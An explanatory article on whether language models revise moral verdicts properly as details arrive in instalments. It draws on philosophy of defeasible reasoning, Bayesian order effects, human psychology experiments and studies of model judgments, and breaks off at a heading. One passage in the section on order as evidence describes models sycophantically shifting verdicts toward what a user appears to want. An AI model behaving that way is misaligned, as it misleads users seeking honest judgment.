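# How language models revise ethical verdicts as a scenario unfolds

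## What it means to revise a moral verdict, and when order should not matter

People often put moral questions to language models piece by piece. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Somebody describes a quarrel or a decision at work, reads the reply, and then adds a fact they had left out. The new fact may call for a different verdict. A verdict here is the model's stated or measured judgment of whether an act is right, permissible or blameworthy, given as a choice or a rating. Researchers have asked whether models settle on an early verdict and then change it too little, and whether the same morally relevant details lead to a different verdict when they come in a different order. Most of their experiments used models older than the strongest ones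 of late 2026.

A short story shows what is at stake. It comes in four instalments, each of which arrives before the reader knows the rest.

1. A man breaks into his neighbour's house.
2. He rummages through the rooms and leaves damage behind him.
3. He does the same at a second house.
4. Both houses were on fire, and he was searching for children he knew to be trapped inside.

After three instalments the man looks like a burglar and it is reasonable to blame him, but after the fourth it no longer is. Revising a verdict means changing it in response to a new instalment, as almost any reader does here.

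### Two ways a late detail can work

The fire in the fourth instalment changes what the earlier details meant, so that the forced entry and the ransacked rooms stop counting against the man and become part of a rescue. A story like this is a moral garden path, named after the garden-path sentence in linguistics, whose opening invites a reading that a later part shows to be wrong. If the fourth instalment had instead revealed that the man once jumped onto a subway line to save a baby as a train approached, that rescue might outweigh the break-ins in a reader's judgment, but they would still count against him.

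Mann and Ferguson (2015), in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, gave participants much the same story with each of the two endings. Mann describes the results in an article of the same title for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Participants who learned of the fire completely reversed their implicit evaluation of the man, meaning their spontaneous reaction to him on an indirect test. The subway rescue produced a much smaller shift, although a pilot test had found the two rescues equally positive. Participants' views on how much the new details changed the meaning of the earlier story predicted their final evaluation. A spontaneous reaction to a person differs from a considered verdict on an act, so the result does not settle how people revise verdicts. It is still a good reason to test details that add a reason separately from details that change the meaning of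 earlier ones, since a reader who handles the first kind well may fail to reinterpret the story when given the second.

### Judgments that a further fact can overturn

The verdict after the third instalment was a defeasible judgment, meaning that it was reasonable given what the reader knew but a further fact could defeat it. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a broken promise. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee ordinarily ought to keep the promise. If they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency, keeping it would be wrong. The promise still has force, and the friend still deserves an explanation, but the emergency matters more.

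The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines such reasoning as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. A deductively valid conclusion still follows when premises are added, but a defeasible one may not. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of fact that can defeat a defeasible conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence bears on the conclusion in the usual way. For example, if a wall looks red, learning that all the light in the room is red gives one reason to doubt that the wall's appearance shows its color. In the coffee case, the emergency is a rebutting defeater. The fire is partly each kind, because it undercuts the inference from forced entry to burglary and also gives a reason to praise the man.

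The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that context can switch a moral reason off or even reverse it. The pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but pleasure at other people's suffering counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives a milder example. If a remark is funny, that is a reason to make it, but if it would also offend, the humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. Some philosophers hold instead that the full reason was always longer (say, that the remark is funny and hurts nobody), so nothing switched off when the offence came to light. The dispute matters little here, because both sides can reach the same final verdict once all the facts are known, and they differ over how to describe the reasoning that leads to it.

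Early verdicts also depend on assumptions about what a story leaves out. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, noticed that people who hear a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe assume there is no bridge, because nobody has mentioned one. A reader of the first three instalments likewise assumes there is no fire. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built a system that asks about such missing details. Delphi was an early model that judged short descriptions of acts as good, ok or bad, and the system learned to ask the question whose possible answers would make Delphi's judgments differ most. If someone offers a cup of coffee, asking "to whom?" is more useful than asking "when?", because the recipient might be a toddler.

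So we cannot tell whether a model is consistent or has good judgment just from whether its verdict changed. A model under-revises when it changes its verdict less than the new information warrants, and over-revises when it changes its verdict more than the information warrants. Both definitions need a standard for how much change is warranted.

### A worked example in odds

Probability theory supplies one. Suppose that a shop's till is short at closing time, and the question is whether the cashier is to blame. At the outset blame and innocence are equally likely, so the odds of blame are 1. Then two details come in. The cashier had asked for an advance on her wages that week, which is four times as likely if she took the money as if she did not. And an engineer finds a fault in the till, which is eight times as likely if she is innocent. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, handles each detail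 by a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the detail if she is to blame ÷ probability of the detail if she is not)

The odds of blame are then 1 × 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, which is a probability of 33%. If the fault comes first, the calculation is 1 × 1/8 × 4, which gives the same probability. Bart Jacobs proves the general result in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025). Each update multiplies the probability of every possibility by a number that reflects the evidence, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, two updates give the same final probabilities in either order. In one of Jacobs's examples, two yearly bird counts change an estimate of the mix of species in an area, and swapping the years does not change the final estimate.

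An order effect is a difference in the final verdict caused only by the order in which the same information arrives. Counting changes in the odds as doublings, a logarithmic scale, shows how one arises. The request for an advance adds two doublings to the odds of blame and the fault removes three, for a total of minus one. A reader who gives the second detail only half its strength gets a different total for each order. With the request first, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 doublings, or odds of about 1.41 and a 59% chance of blame. With the fault first, it is −3 + 1 = −2 doublings, or odds of 1/4 and a 20% chance. This is a primacy effect, in which earlier information counts for more. Halving the first detail instead swaps the two results and produces a recency effect, in which later information counts for more. The belief-adjustment model, a psychological theory of step-by-step updating, is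 meant to predict when people show each effect.

| How the reader weighs the details | Request first, fault second | Fault first, request second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in full | 33% | 33% | Correct in either order |
| Second at half strength | 59% | 20% | Primacy |
| First at half strength | 20% | 59% | Recency |
| Both at half strength | 41% | 41% | Under-revision, no order effect |
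| The fault at half strength, wherever it comes | 59% | 59% | Under-revision, no order effect |

The bottom two rows show that a reader can pass an experiment's test of order perfectly and still revise too little, either by halving the strength of every detail or by being slow to credit evidence of innocence. A recency effect also doesn't prove over-revision. In the third row, it comes from neglecting the first detail, though counting the second detail at double strength would also produce one, with final figures of 6% and 67%.

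Testing whether order affects a verdict doesn't require knowing the right verdict. Tennant and colleagues compare this to arithmetic, where anyone who holds that 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5 has made a mistake somewhere, and we can tell without checking their working. Under-revision is harder to establish because someone must first say how far the verdict should have moved.

The fixed multipliers suit the till, where the two details have little to do with each other, but in a garden path the details interact. Suppose a break-in alone multiplies the odds of blame by 4, a fire alone leaves them unchanged, and the two together multiply them by 1/8. A reader who learns of the break-in first must divide the odds by 32 on learning of the fire, while a reader who learns of the fire first must divide them by only 8 on learning of the break-in. If both start at even odds, both finish at 11%. Order can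 therefore change how large the last revision should be, even when the final verdict is the same.

There is an obvious objection to all this. Bayes' rule governs uncertainty about facts, and a moral question can remain hard when every fact is settled. It is unclear what "four times as likely" would mean if the puzzle were how heavily a promise weighs against a friend's safety. The numbers are best taken as a model of revision rather than a recipe for ethics. But the demand for the same final verdict in either order survives the objection, since it requires only that the verdict depend on the facts of the case and not on the sequence of the telling. (Even within probability theory the demand has exceptions: *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* notes that Jeffrey's rule, an alternative method of updating, can give different results in different orders.)

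### Other kinds of order

Everything so far concerns the order of details within one case. Much of the literature on "order" in model judgments instead concerns the order of the answer options. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, a 2026 paper on cognitive biases in models, describes order bias as preferring an option because of its position. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) checks for this bias with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. One version of the prompt requests an answer of "Yes or No" and another requests "No or Yes", while the facts and their sequence stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats answer position as one of several components of yes-no bias. The usual remedy is to run both orders, as *Do large language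 models rank moral values?* (2026) does when it shows a model two situations and asks which is morally worse.

The order of separate cases can matter too. People tend to judge a bad deed less harshly when it follows a worse one, a finding that *Think Before You Lie* (2026) attributes to Parducci (1968). The 2026 paper presented its dilemmas to models one at a time and left open whether seeing several in a row would change their answers. Such a change would reflect a shift in the model's standard of judgment, and would not show whether the model can take account of a fact introduced late in a single case.

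### When order is evidence

The order of the details should sometimes affect the verdict, partly because readers take the order of telling for the order of events. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* gives the example of "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". Bob seems kind when the sentences come in that order, but when they are reversed he may seem to have something to do with the illness. Apologising and then hitting someone is also different from hitting them and then apologising. A fair test therefore has to make the order of events clear in the text before it shuffles the order of telling.

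Speakers also choose what to say last. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, reviews studies by Krosnick, Li and Lehman in which participants weighed a general statistic against a description of a particular case. When the two conflicted, participants gave more weight to whichever came last. Memory did not explain this recency effect, which largely vanished when the experimenters said that they had chosen the order at random. Participants had apparently been following the conversational convention that people save the important point for the end. In a fill-in-the-blanks dialogue, one speaker mentions a brother-in-law's unreliable Saab and a magazine survey that favours Saabs over Volvos. Most participants assumed that the speaker would buy whichever car the second piece of information favoured.

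The same goes for what a speaker holds back. Someone who tells a flattering version of a quarrel and admits only at the end to having thrown the first punch reveals something about how they see it. This is consistent with the odds calculation, because the evidence now includes the speaker's choice of order as well as the facts. Reading such signals carries a risk, however, because a user may bring up new considerations in later turns to win the model over, as Tennant and colleagues point out. A model that follows the user's lead may be sensibly inferring what matters to the user, or it may be sycophantic, shifting its answer towards what the user seems to want. Order should make no difference when it carries no information and the reader has no reason to think that it does. Shuffling the details meets only the first condition, unless the prompt says that the order is random.

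### How a chat model receives the instalments

In a single-turn test, the model gets all the instalments in one message and replies once. In a multi-turn test, they come in separate messages, and the model replies after each. For every reply it receives the whole conversation so far, including its earlier replies, so any verdict it gave on the man after the second instalment is part of the input when it judges him after the fourth. A multi-turn test can therefore mix the effect of late information with the effect of the model's earlier replies. A single-turn test removes those replies, but the model still processes the text from beginning to end, and what it has computed for the early words stays fixed as it processes later ones.

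## Experiments on people: first impressions, late evidence and blame

Psychologists were studying order effects decades before language models existed. In some experiments, people gave more weight to the first details they heard, and in others to the last. Part of the difference comes from when the experimenter asked for a judgment.

### Asch's two lists

The best-known early result is a primacy effect in impressions of character, rather than in verdicts on acts. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, the social psychologist Solomon Asch (1946) gave two groups the same six traits and asked for a written sketch of the person. The first group (34 people) heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and the second (24 people) heard the list in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person whose shortcomings did not overshadow his merits, while most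 of the second described someone whose serious difficulties held back his abilities.

Asch proposed that the first traits give the impression a direction, and that people then fit the later traits to it where they can. On this account, early traits not only weigh heavily but also change what later ones mean. Participants tended to take "impulsive" and "critical" in a good sense when the list began with "intelligent" and in a bad sense when it began with "envious". In another of Asch's experiments, people wrote synonyms for the last words of a list. After "kind, wise, honest", some wrote "fearless" or "helpful" for "strong", and after "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous", some wrote "ruthless" or "overbearing". This is the reverse of the story of the burning houses, where a late detail changed the meaning of early ones.

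Waning attention would also give more weight to the traits at the start of a list, and reversing the list cannot by itself rule that out. But waning attention does not easily explain the shift in "impulsive", which came third in one list and fourth in the other.

Many people did not show the effect. When Asch read the reversed list and then the original to 24 new people, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not. Some of the 10 explained that they had waited for the whole list before forming a view.

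Asch also tried a list of good qualities that ended with one dubious trait, "evasive". Some people played the word down or left it out of their impression, while others dropped their first impression and formed a new one. So a group's average can make it look as if everyone revised slightly too little, when some members did not revise at all and others started again. The same could be true of an average over a language model's answers.

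In another experiment, Asch came close to asking for a verdict before all the information was in. He split the six traits into two sets of three and presented them as two different people. After 52 participants had written a sketch of each, he revealed that both sets described one person. Of the 52, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, mostly because the two sets seemed contradictory. Only 9 of 24 people who had heard all six traits together reported any difficulty, and two of them mentioned a contradiction. Even so, 33 of the 52 said they had formed a new impression, while 12 had combined the old ones and 7 had done some of both. The earlier sketches made revision harder without preventing it, though some of the difficulty must have come from having believed in two people.

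### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a formula for how people change a belief as evidence arrives:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the strength of the belief after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is its strength just before. The term s(xₖ) is the strength of the new evidence judged on its own, and R is the reference point against which people judge it. In the version for deciding whether a claim is true, evidence runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. The weight wₖ depends on the current belief:

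- for evidence against the claim, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁
- for evidence in favour, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁)

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. A strong belief can therefore fall much further than it can rise. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

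For the cashier in the odds example, suppose belief in her guilt starts at 0.5, α and β are both 0.5, her request for an advance counts as +1, and the faulty till counts as −1.

| Order | After the first detail | After the second detail |
|---|---|---|
| Request, then fault | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Fault, then request | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 |

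The last detail has the larger effect in both orders, which is a recency effect. Equal and opposite pieces of evidence should cancel and return the belief to 0.5, but the second adjustment overshoots because the first detail has left the belief with more room to move in the opposite direction.

For evidence of +1 and −1, the two final beliefs differ by α × β, here 0.25, whatever the starting point. Weaker evidence shrinks this gap in proportion. If both details point the same way, there is no gap, because each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to certainty and the order of the fractions doesn't matter. Ibrahim and Shehata report the same predictions, strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

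Hogarth and Einhorn have a second version for tasks in which people estimate a quantity. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains that people in these tasks judge new evidence in relation to their current belief, so the result behaves like a moving average. This version can produce order effects even when every detail points the same way. Suppose that lying to the manager suggests a blame rating of 1, that arriving late suggests 0.6, and that the reader always moves half the distance to the new figure. Starting from 0.5, the lie followed by the lateness gives 0.75 and then 0.675, so learning that the cashier was also late lowers her blame rating. The lateness followed by the lie gives 0.55 and then 0.775. The first version, with the two details entered as +1 and +0.2, ends at 0.775 in either order. It is not obvious which version fits a moral rating, since "how much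 blame does she deserve?" could be a question about a quantity or a way of asking whether she did wrong.

A Bayesian who gives too little weight to existing beliefs will also show recency. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models people who watch a series of beads and estimate which hidden box the beads come from. Observers who underweight their existing belief at every step favour the latest beads, while those who only give the wrong weight to new beads show no order effect. In the cashier's case, halving the doublings accumulated so far before adding each new detail has the same result as counting the first detail at half strength.

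### One judgment at the end, or one after every item

The formula describes step-by-step judgment, in which people answer after every item. In end-of-sequence judgment, they answer once, after the last item. Hogarth and Einhorn suppose that people in this case can form an anchor from the first item and adjust it once for all the later items combined. If they adjust too little, early information counts for too much.

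The prediction changes when the material is complicated. Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that combining many items at the end strains memory, so on Hogarth and Einhorn's account people adjust their judgement as they go, even when they have to answer only once. In a long series, people also become less responsive to each new item, which gives early items more influence.

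| Material | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple series | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series of complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

Experiments on step-by-step updating have mostly found recency, as the formula predicts. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items differed more in strength. Training the participants did not remove it. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people practiced classifying planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, and they still showed recency after repeated trials with feedback. But the effect may occur in only a minority of people. In Sarnoff's experiments,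 only a quarter to a third of participants showed it. They overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed.

Research on legal judgment has produced less consistent results. Most studies of the order of evidence within a trial have found recency, according to the review in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), but some have found primacy and at least one has found both. Qiao and Lagnado suspected that some of the disagreement came from how experimenters collected the judgments. They wrote a case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose convictions for murdering her two infant sons were overturned on appeal. In their first study, 159 people read either the prosecution evidence or the defence evidence first. Some gave a probability of guilt and a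 verdict after every piece, and others only after each side's complete set.

People who judged piece by piece showed a clear recency effect. Their final probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted too. People who judged set by set showed no significant effect of order, although Hogarth and Einhorn predict recency for material this complex. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these participants had built a story instead. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model to explain how jurors decide. In this model, people combine the evidence into one causal narrative, and the order of the pieces matters less than how well they fit together.

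The second study analysed responses from 93 people, who judged the first set piece by piece and the second all at once. The final figures were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last. That difference could be chance, though the sample could also be too small to detect a modest recency effect. The result suggests that late evidence gains its extra influence when people judge it in pieces. Giving verdicts on the early evidence did not make people stick to them.

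Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if she were not. They used these ratings to calculate the probability of guilt each person should have reached under Bayes' rule. Participants who judged piece by piece stayed close to the calculated values, even though they showed recency. Both findings can hold because the calculation used each participant's own ratings. Someone who finds a piece of evidence stronger when it contradicts what they have just read can apply the rule and still reach a different conclusion in each order. The calculation also could not cover the first piece, because nobody had given a probability before reading it. Participants who judged set by set departed from the rule in one order. After hearing the prosecution before the defence, they put guilt at 50%, while their own ratings implied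 63%. They had revised too far in the defendant's favour, although their condition showed no order effect.

### Intention and outcome

Guilt in a trial is mostly a question of fact, but a moral verdict can be difficult even when the facts are clear, as when someone intends harm but causes none. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) tested whether the order in which intention and outcome are presented matters in such cases. In each of 64 everyday vignettes, they varied whether a character intended harm and whether someone was injured. In one, Steve puts a box of tins on a high shelf while Nathan works below. Steve believes either that the shelf will break or that it will hold, and it then either breaks or holds.

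Participants read the vignette in stages, starting with the context and the act, followed by Steve's belief and the outcome in either order. The text then disappeared, and they had four seconds to assign 0 to 6 punishment tokens. When the outcome came first, the vignette reported the belief in the past tense ("Steve thought that the shelf would break") to keep the order of events clear. The analysis covered 37 French-speaking students.

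| Case | Intention first, outcome last | Outcome first, intention last |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted harm (meant harm, caused none) | 3.02 | 3.31 |
| Accidental harm (meant none, caused harm) | 1.50 | 1.32 |

In both rows the last piece of information counted for more. Attempted harm drew more punishment when the bad intention came last, and accidental harm drew more when the injury came last. The first difference was clearly significant, but the second fell just short (p = .056). Order mattered only when intention and outcome conflicted, as the belief-adjustment formula predicts. Leloup and colleagues also found that intention explained 69% of the variation in ratings when it came first and 76% when it came last, while outcome explained 8% when it came first and 14% when it came last.

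These effects are small. The largest is 0.29 of a token on a scale of six, whereas an intention to harm raised the average punishment by about 2.9 tokens, whether readers learned of it early or late.

The direction of the effect still doesn't fit well with Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of primacy when people give a single answer to something this short and simple. Perhaps the staged display encouraged participants to update their judgment as they went, or the time limit favoured whatever was fresh in memory. Schwarz describes a conversational habit of saving the important point for last, which could also have contributed because nothing told participants that the order was arbitrary. Order also affected professional judges in an experiment by Enescu and Kuhn, cited by Leloup and colleagues. The judges watched a mock trial over a road accident and convicted less often when an independent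 eyewitness for the defence testified last.

### When an excuse arrives late

None of this measures whether people revise an earlier moral verdict enough. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* found that people readily changed their judgments of fairness when the context changed, though it lists four reasons to expect too little revision: people tend to keep a decision they have made, to like an option better for having chosen it, to pay less attention to information that does not fit their first impression, and to adjust too little from a starting estimate.

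Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle reached a similar conclusion about blame in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019). Across six experiments, participants judged how much blame someone deserved for a violation, learned more about its cause or the person's thinking, and judged again. They changed their ratings in proportion to the strength of the new information and did not anchor on their first answer. Mitigating facts lowered blame about as readily as aggravating facts raised it, even when a second task occupied participants' attention. However, biases could appear when people judged members of an outgroup.

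Monroe and Malle explain this even-handedness by arguing that accusers may have to justify their accusations to others, which gives them a motive to take the evidence seriously. The findings count against the idea that people generally stick to an early verdict. They do not prove that people revise by the right amount, because ratings can rise and fall in proportion to the evidence and still move too little or too much overall.

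Other studies have found that people revise their judgments more readily in one direction than the other, but they disagree about which. Much of the older work on impressions of character found a negativity bias, in which bad information about somebody changed people's impressions more than good information did. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias" in updating*, found the reverse when late information recast a moral dilemma, partly because participants attributed the person's behaviour to outside causes. The two biases can coexist if people are answering different questions in each case. One bad deed may reveal a lot about someone's character, whereas a late fact about the situation can show that an apparently bad deed was never evidence of bad character, as the fire did in the burglary story.

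The basis for the first verdict also seems to matter. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* describes an experiment in which some participants first learned only whether a person shared their preferences. They rated the like-minded person as more moral than the other (4.95 against 4.37 on average), but the difference disappeared once they received information about the person's moral conduct. People may easily give up a verdict based on so little evidence, so this result is weaker evidence about how they revise verdicts that were reasonable when they made them.

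### Order effects between whole dilemmas

Other studies vary the order in which people judge complete cases. Most people approve of pulling the lever in the trolley problem (Switch), and most disapprove of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley (Push). People who have just judged Push approve of Switch less often, but judging Switch first barely affects verdicts on Push. Wiegmann and Waldmann attribute this to Switch being more ambiguous. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar order effects even among professional philosophers. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, 1,023 people judged pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In each pair, verdicts on one case were stable, while verdicts on the other depended on whether it came first or second. Some of those verdicts moved away from the verdict on the first case, which a simple wish to be consistent would not explain. In all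 these studies, the first case changes which principle or consideration people bring to the second. This differs from revising a verdict, because people have all the facts of each case before they judge it.

Earlier questions can have the same influence. In a second experiment, Leloup and colleagues asked one group how wrong the acts in 32 vignettes were and then how much punishment the acts in another 32 deserved. A second group answered in the opposite order. People who rated wrongness first gave accidental harm a punishment rating of 1.59, compared with 2.36 from people who rated punishment first. Thinking about wrongness apparently drew people's attention to intention, and they kept attending to it in new cases. The difference is about four times as large as the effect of swapping the order of intention and outcome within accidental-harm vignettes, so an experimenter who changes both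 the question and the order of the facts could easily mistake one effect for the other.

### What the human results predict for language models

A chat model that gives a verdict after each instalment is in much the same position as a person judging step by step. If it behaves as people do, it should show recency, and Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that the effect should weaken with fewer, larger instalments. There is no agreed human result for a single-turn test with one verdict at the end. Asch found primacy with lists of traits, Leloup and colleagues found slight recency with short moral vignettes, and Qiao and Lagnado found no reliable effect with a criminal case.

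The human evidence gives only limited support to the worry that early verdicts stick. Asch's participants found it hard to merge two finished impressions, but most managed it, and people in the blame experiments revised their judgments readily. A language model that kept its first verdict would therefore differ from the usual human pattern in judging blame, although primacy is a well-known bias in other human judgments.

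The causes that psychologists propose may not apply to language models. A model that still has the whole conversation in its input does not have to remember a vignette that is no longer on the screen, and it does not face the social consequences that make people careful about blaming. But its input also contains its own earlier verdicts word for word, whereas Leloup's students had given none before they assigned their tokens. Similar order effects in people and models could therefore have different causes, and a remedy that works for one might not work for the other.

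The prediction that carries over most easily to language models is that order will affect verdicts when considerations conflict. Leloup and colleagues found order effects where intention and outcome conflicted, and the first version of the belief-adjustment formula gives none when all the evidence points the same way. An experimenter who reorders only considerations on one side of a question could find no effect on a model's verdict and miss a large one that appears when the considerations conflict.

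## Single-prompt comparisons: which details change a model's verdict

Suppose a model blames a man for breaking into two houses, then reads that both were on fire, and still blames him. Its first verdict may have influenced the second, or it might have blamed him anyway because it always gives the fires too little weight. An experimenter can check by giving the model the story in a single message, once with the fires and once without, each in a new conversation. If the model rates the man's conduct −3 without the fires and +3 with them, then moving only from −3 to 0 during a conversation is under-revision by the model's own standard. If it answers −3 to both single messages, a final −3 in the conversation is no evidence about revision.

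Single-prompt comparisons have to come before any test of revision. Comparing two versions of a case that differ only in wording also measures how much verdicts vary when nothing relevant has changed, and an order effect has to be distinguishable from this variation.

### Contexts that make an act better or worse

Pyatkin and colleagues built a system that asked about missing details, and sorted the possible answers into strengtheners, which support the default verdict on an act, and weakeners, which count against it. Lying to a friend is usually wrong, but it may be acceptable if the lie protects the friend's life. A second model generated answers of both kinds, and 25% of the answers to the system's questions flipped the verdict of Delphi, the model that judged the acts. For questions that began with "why", the figure was 22%, so motives seem to be among the details that matter most.

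*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger collection called delta-Rules-of-Thumb, with 578,000 contexts for 115,000 everyday actions. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". Each context comes with a reason, such as that a fire in a field of dry grass is worse because it is likely to burn out of control. Language models wrote the contexts, and human checkers accepted about 86% of a sample. The labels give only the direction in which a context should move the verdict, so they can show that a model changed its verdict in the wrong direction but not that it changed it too little.

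### Small edits that change the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) measured how much verdicts shift when a small edit changes a scenario's meaning. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in each of 30 short descriptions of acts from earlier studies. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both sets.

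| Act | Edit | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard | to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free prisoners | wrongfully → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps in the neighbourhood | for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying from a classmate | exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

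On average, the edits moved people's ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 0.75, and Llama-3.1 70B's by 1.18. The ratings of Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. In the last row of the table, GPT-4o-mini's rating moved further than people's did, which shows that it could respond to an edit.

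On the original items, all four models' verdicts had correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. So a model can match human verdicts on familiar cases and still miss the details on which those verdicts depend. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. Alternatively, the models may have treated some edits as mistakes and judged a more predictable version of the sentence. For example, one reworded item has a person closing the elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". The instructions said that surprising words were not errors, but the models may not have followed them.

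The human averages aren't an ideal standard either. Ratings of the "shave" item had a standard deviation of 2.26, so an average near zero hides a lot of disagreement. The models are also old: the newest, Centaur, builds on one from 2024. But the study does show how easily a test of revision could go wrong with a model like GPT-4o-mini. If its verdict on the beard didn't change after a late instalment revealed that the elder had only wanted a shave, the early verdict may not be the cause.

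### A patient who stops

Newer models responded much more like people in a study of medical responsibility. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models released between December 2024 and spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before answering, which made 19 configurations.

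In the scenario, Patients A and B both need a kidney, and the hospital has chosen A because B drinks heavily, uses drugs, smokes or eats badly. The patients are otherwise alike. In one version, B continued the habit after the diagnosis, and in the other, B stopped. The models rated B's responsibility on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

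| B's responsibility for | Fall in people's ratings if B stopped | Fall in models' ratings if B stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The habit | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The kidney failure | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Not getting the kidney | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The models changed their ratings in the same pattern as people, but by slightly more on every question. B's decision to stop came after the diagnosis, so it cannot have affected what caused the disease, although continuing might have made it worse. Perhaps the rating for kidney failure should hardly have changed, in which case both people and models changed it too much. Because people can be wrong, agreement with them does not show that the models revised by the right amount.

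The researchers also varied whether B had known about the health risk, could easily have found out, or had no easy access to the information. People's ratings barely changed, while nearly every model configuration was more sensitive than people on every question. The models blamed B much less when B had no easy access to the information, and their ratings fell about as much when B was misinformed. Models therefore respond to some contextual details, and which ones affect them more than people depends on the case.

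Results also depended on the question. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose A, while the models chose random selection in 82.6% of trials. A model's answer to that question could stay the same while its judgment of B's responsibility changed substantially, so an experimenter who asked only about the kidney might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the new detail. Models were also less likely to say that losing the kidney was B's "fault" than that B was "responsible" for it, while this difference in wording had little effect on people's answers.

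The main runs kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the study with every question in a fresh conversation and found the same patterns, so the models' earlier answers did not cause those patterns.

### Consequences, suffering and family ties

Some added details fall between a new fact and a change of emphasis. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, across three forms of the question and both orders of the options. Averaging over these forms removed much of the influence of question format.

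The models ranged from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off where possible. Nearly all became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the stated benefits had the largest effect on most of them. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and stated benefits (8.3).

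Models that more firmly rejected rule-breaking in the basic dilemmas shifted about as much as the others when context was added. This comparison is between whole models, so it gives little evidence about whether a firm verdict on one dilemma resists change. A model could also agree with people about the basic dilemmas without responding to the same additions as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, matched the human verdict on only 35% of the basic dilemmas, yet its responses to vivid suffering tracked people's better than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matched on 50%.

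### Relevant details in a crowded story

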